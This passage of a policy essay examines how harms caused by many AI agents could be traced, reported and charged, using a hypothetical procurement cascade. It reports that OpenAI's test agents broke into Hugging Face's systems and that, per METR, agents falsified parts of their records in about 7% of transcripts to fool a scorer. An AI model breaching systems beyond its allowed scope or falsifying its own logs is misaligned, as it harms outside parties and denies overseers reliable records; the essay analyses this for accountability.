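The figures come from *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the cloud security company Wiz. Wiz gained access to the platform's database and counted the registered owners, who had 88 agents each on average, rather than trying to trace the agents one by one. Moltbook had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI system or a person with a script.

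According to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), agents can register without linking to a human operator, so the true number of people may be higher than reported. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) found that only about 185,000 agents, or 12% of those registered, posted or commented during the study. Most of the 1.5 million were therefore inactive in that period, and the number of active agents may have been much closer to the number of owners.

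*The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) used 61 days of data from the platform but could not determine whether any given agent was acting autonomously, following a person's directions or being operated directly by a person. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* adds that weak verification made impersonation easy, so a post under a known agent's name might have come from someone else.

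The same uncertainty would matter in the procurement market if 880 unidentified agents all reordered within seconds. They might belong to 880 hospitals or to ten buyers with 88 agents each. If there were only ten buyers, the operator could solve the problem by calling each of them, but it would need to know who they were.

### How long it took to trace the attack on Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 should have been much easier to trace than a cascade, because all the agents belonged to OpenAI and were running in its own tests, and OpenAI held most of the records. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

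| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI staff to unexpected agent activity, but they let the test continue |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data were affected |
| 19 July | A new alert at OpenAI reveals suspicious activity, with no known link to Hugging Face |
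| 20 July | The two companies compare records and find a likely link |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face did not know who was behind the attack when it disclosed it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI did not know either when it asked about its own data the next day. The companies discovered the link nine days after the first compromise, when they saw that the same stolen credentials and outside account appeared in both investigations. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

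Finding out what the agents had done took longer. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack began. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research had spent six days at OpenAI, working from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 extremely long transcripts. They had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

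METR estimates that about 1,200 agents communicated with one another and about 700 joined the attack, but a small part of their activity is missing from its data. In roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, the agents had falsified some of the record, though only on a small scale.

If the harm had passed through five agents, each from a different firm, the investigators would have needed records from all five firms. If each agent's transcript independently had a 7% chance of being partly false, the chance that at least one was partly false would be 1 − 0.93⁵, or about 30%. METR's figure comes from agents that were trying to deceive an automated scorer, so ordinary purchasing agents may falsify much less.

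The firms would also have less reason to cooperate. OpenAI and Hugging Face both wanted to know what had happened, whereas A might fear that opening its logs would help its customers sue it or reveal its methods to B. The investigators would not know what to look for, because every entry in the five firms' logs is an order that a hospital authorised. A break-in, by contrast, leaves traces of things that should not have happened, such as a stranger using stolen credentials.

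A cascade also ends long before anyone could complete such an investigation. The operator therefore has to act on *r* alone and leave the tracing for later, when the firms need to repair their agents and settle who pays.

### The EU's draft guidance on serious incidents

Compulsory incident reports could help with that later work. Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. On 26 September 2025, the European Commission invited comments on draft guidance and a reporting template. It gave early detection of risks as one of the article's aims (*AI Act*, 2025).

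Fernández Ashman and colleagues objected in January 2026 that the draft assumes one system, one occurrence and one cause. If each of the five providers in the procurement market asked whether its own system had malfunctioned, all could answer no, and the authorities might never hear about the cascade. The critics wanted the guidance to cover incidents that arise between systems or build up over many small events, and they wanted a confidential channel for users, researchers and whistleblowers, who may notice a pattern that no provider has a duty to report.

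The Act is somewhat broader than the draft they criticised. It defines a serious incident as one that a system "directly or indirectly" leads to, and a provider must report once it has established a causal link or the reasonable likelihood of one. A provider could therefore report a cascade without proving that its agents were the only cause. But it would still need some evidence that they had contributed, and A's log might not contain any.

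No final version of the guidance appears to be public, so it is unclear whether the Commission accepted the criticism. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final text to apply from 2 August 2026. But in December 2025 the Commission still listed the guidance among the documents it would develop during 2026, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*.

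The duty may also matter little for some time. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Even after that, buying supplies will not be on the list of high-risk uses unless the EU adds it.

### Liability for a harm that several firms cause

A hospital that runs out of gloves could sue, but it would have to show whose conduct caused the shortage. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports on a Washington discussion of who is liable when AI agents act on their own. A negligence claim requires both a failure to take reasonable care and a causal link between that failure and the injury. The panellists warned that liability is harder to establish when several parties have modified the same model.

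Suppose the cascade costs the hospital $10 million and the five firms are equally responsible. Under joint and several liability, the hospital could recover the whole sum from A, which would then claim $2 million from each of the others. If E were bankrupt, the remaining firms would bear its share. Under proportional liability, the hospital would have to collect $2 million from each firm and would lose E's share. Joint and several liability is much better for the hospital, but it still requires tracing the harm. The hospital must show that A's agents contributed, and A must show how much the others did.

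Under California's Assembly Bill 316, in effect since 1 January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can no longer avoid liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. But according to the Cyprus Mail, it can still argue that its own conduct did not lead to the injury or that others share responsibility. After a cascade, A would make these arguments.

Srinivasan discusses the same gap in a post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal. Her example is a chain in which company X's agent passes a task to Y's agent, which calls on Z's, and the harm arises from the combination. She argues that several legal doctrines fit this badly:

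- The rules on defective components assume that a manufacturer chose the parts in advance, but here one agent chose another while the task was running.
- An employer or other principal is liable for actions it authorised, but no person authorised this combination of agents.
- A court can divide the blame among several wrongdoers only if it knows what each contributed, and the agents may have left no record of what they exchanged.

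Srinivasan wants regulators to require a log entry whenever one agent hands work to another, recording the instructions, the output and the developer's identity. She also wants legislators to say how to divide liability. One option she gives is to presume that the developer of the agent that coordinated the others is mainly responsible, unless the developer can show otherwise.

These proposals suit a chain of agents better than a market. In the procurement cascade, A's agent buys the last box of gloves and B's agent finds none left. The two agents exchange no work or messages, so there would be no handoff to log and no coordinator to presume responsible. The operator's record of orders would be far more useful.

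Courts have occasionally held companies liable without tracing the harm to any one of them. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman had developed cancer after her mother took the drug DES during pregnancy, but she could not tell which company had made it. The California Supreme Court allowed her to recover damages from the manufacturers in proportion to their market shares, except from any that could show it had not made the DES her mother took. Under this rule, each of the five firms would owe the hospital a fifth of its loss. But courts have seldom applied the rule to other products. It also requires the products to be interchangeable, and if B's agents already waited ten minutes before reordering, B would argue that its agents were not interchangeable with the other firms' agents.

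### A charge on the shared measure

A regulator could also give every firm a reason to prevent the harm without finding out who caused it. The economist Kathleen Segerson's *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control* (1988) proposed a way to do this for pollution such as fertiliser that washes off many farms into one river. A regulator can measure the pollution in the river but cannot tell how much came from each farm.

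Segerson's solution is to charge each polluter based on total pollution. If the measured pollution *X* exceeds a target *X*\*, every polluter pays *t*(*X* − *X*\*). The regulator sets the rate *t* equal to the harm that one more unit of pollution does to everyone, so each polluter pays for the full harm of any pollution it adds.

In the procurement market, *X* is *r* and the target *X*\* is 0.8. Suppose that every 0.01 of *r* above the target costs the buyers $1,500 a day, and that *t* is set at that amount. With *r* at 0.85, each firm pays 5 × $1,500 = $7,500 a day. A firm can lower *r* by 0.01 by slowing some of its agents, which costs it $1,000 a day in lost business. Lowering *r* by a second 0.01 would cost it another $2,000 a day.

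A will take the first step because it costs $1,000 and reduces A's own charge by $1,500. It won't take the second, which costs more than it saves. The other four firms make the same calculation, so *r* falls by 5 × 0.01 to exactly 0.8 and no firm owes a charge. If a firm then let its agents speed up again, it would gain $1,000 and owe $1,500. Together, the firms spend $5,000 a day to prevent $7,500 of harm.

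This works only if each firm pays the full rate. If the five split a single charge, each would save only $300 by taking the first step, so all would wait, as in the linear game.

The regulator needs to know only *r* and which firms have agents in the market. It does not have to trace any order, because each firm knows what its own agents do and can decide whether slowing them is worthwhile. But a firm that enters the market through unlabelled agents would escape the charge, so the scheme still needs some way to identify which firm an agent belongs to. The charge gives firms a reason to repair their reordering rules, but it comes after the event, so it cannot stop a cascade that is already under way.

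### Laboratory tests and objections

Economists have tested such charges on volunteers, who choose how much to produce and earn money according to the result. In *Exogenous Targeting Instruments as a Solution to Group Moral Hazards* (2002), John Spraggon found that the charge could bring a group's total production close to the target, although individual volunteers often chose more or less than the theory predicted.

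In Segerson's original scheme, the charge becomes a payment to the polluters when pollution falls below the target. Cochard, Willinger and Xepapadeas compared this scheme with a charge alone in *Efficiency of Nonpoint Source Pollution Instruments* (2005), an experiment in which the players also suffered from the pollution. The charge alone worked very well, but adding the payment left the players worse off than they were with no policy.

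The payment could lead firms to collude. If the five firms acted together, each reduction of 0.01 below the target would earn them $1,500 each, or $7,500 in total. If every further step costs a firm $1,000 more than the one before, the group would profit most by having each firm take seven steps, which would bring *r* down to 0.5. The regulator would then owe the firms $225,000 a day for slowing their agents far more than the hospitals needed. Poe, Segerson and colleagues saw similar behaviour in a 2004 experiment, in which players who could talk to each other cut pollution below the target to earn more. A charge with no payment below the target removes this incentive.

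A company could also use the charge to hurt its rivals. Once *r* is at 0.8, B could let some of its agents speed up again at a net cost of $500 a day, and every rival would owe $1,500. A rich company might accept that loss to drive out a small one.

Many people would also find the charge unfair. If B slowed all its agents long ago and the other four firms do nothing, B still pays $7,500 a day for a cascade it did not cause. Together the firms pay $37,500 a day for a harm of $7,500. A newcomer with a handful of agents owes as much as the market leader. Every firm also pays more if a strike at the suppliers pushes *r* up. The regulator could charge small firms a lower rate, but a rate below $1,000 for each 0.01 would give them no reason to take even the first step.

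These objections may explain why governments have rarely used such charges. Florida came close with its 1994 Everglades law, which taxes farmland south of Lake Okeechobee by the acre. Farmers earn credits against the tax if the phosphorus leaving the whole area falls by more than 25%, no matter which farms achieve the reduction.

Nobody appears to have proposed Segerson's charge for AI agents. Reid and colleagues suggest a charge for shared resources, but each agent would pay for its own use, so the operator would have to know whose agent it was. The panel that Keith describes discussed insurance modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, under which American nuclear operators all contribute if an accident at one plant exceeds that plant's own cover. That would make companies pay for harm they did not cause, as Segerson's charge does. But a nuclear accident happens at a known plant, and the contributions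 are due only after the damage is done.
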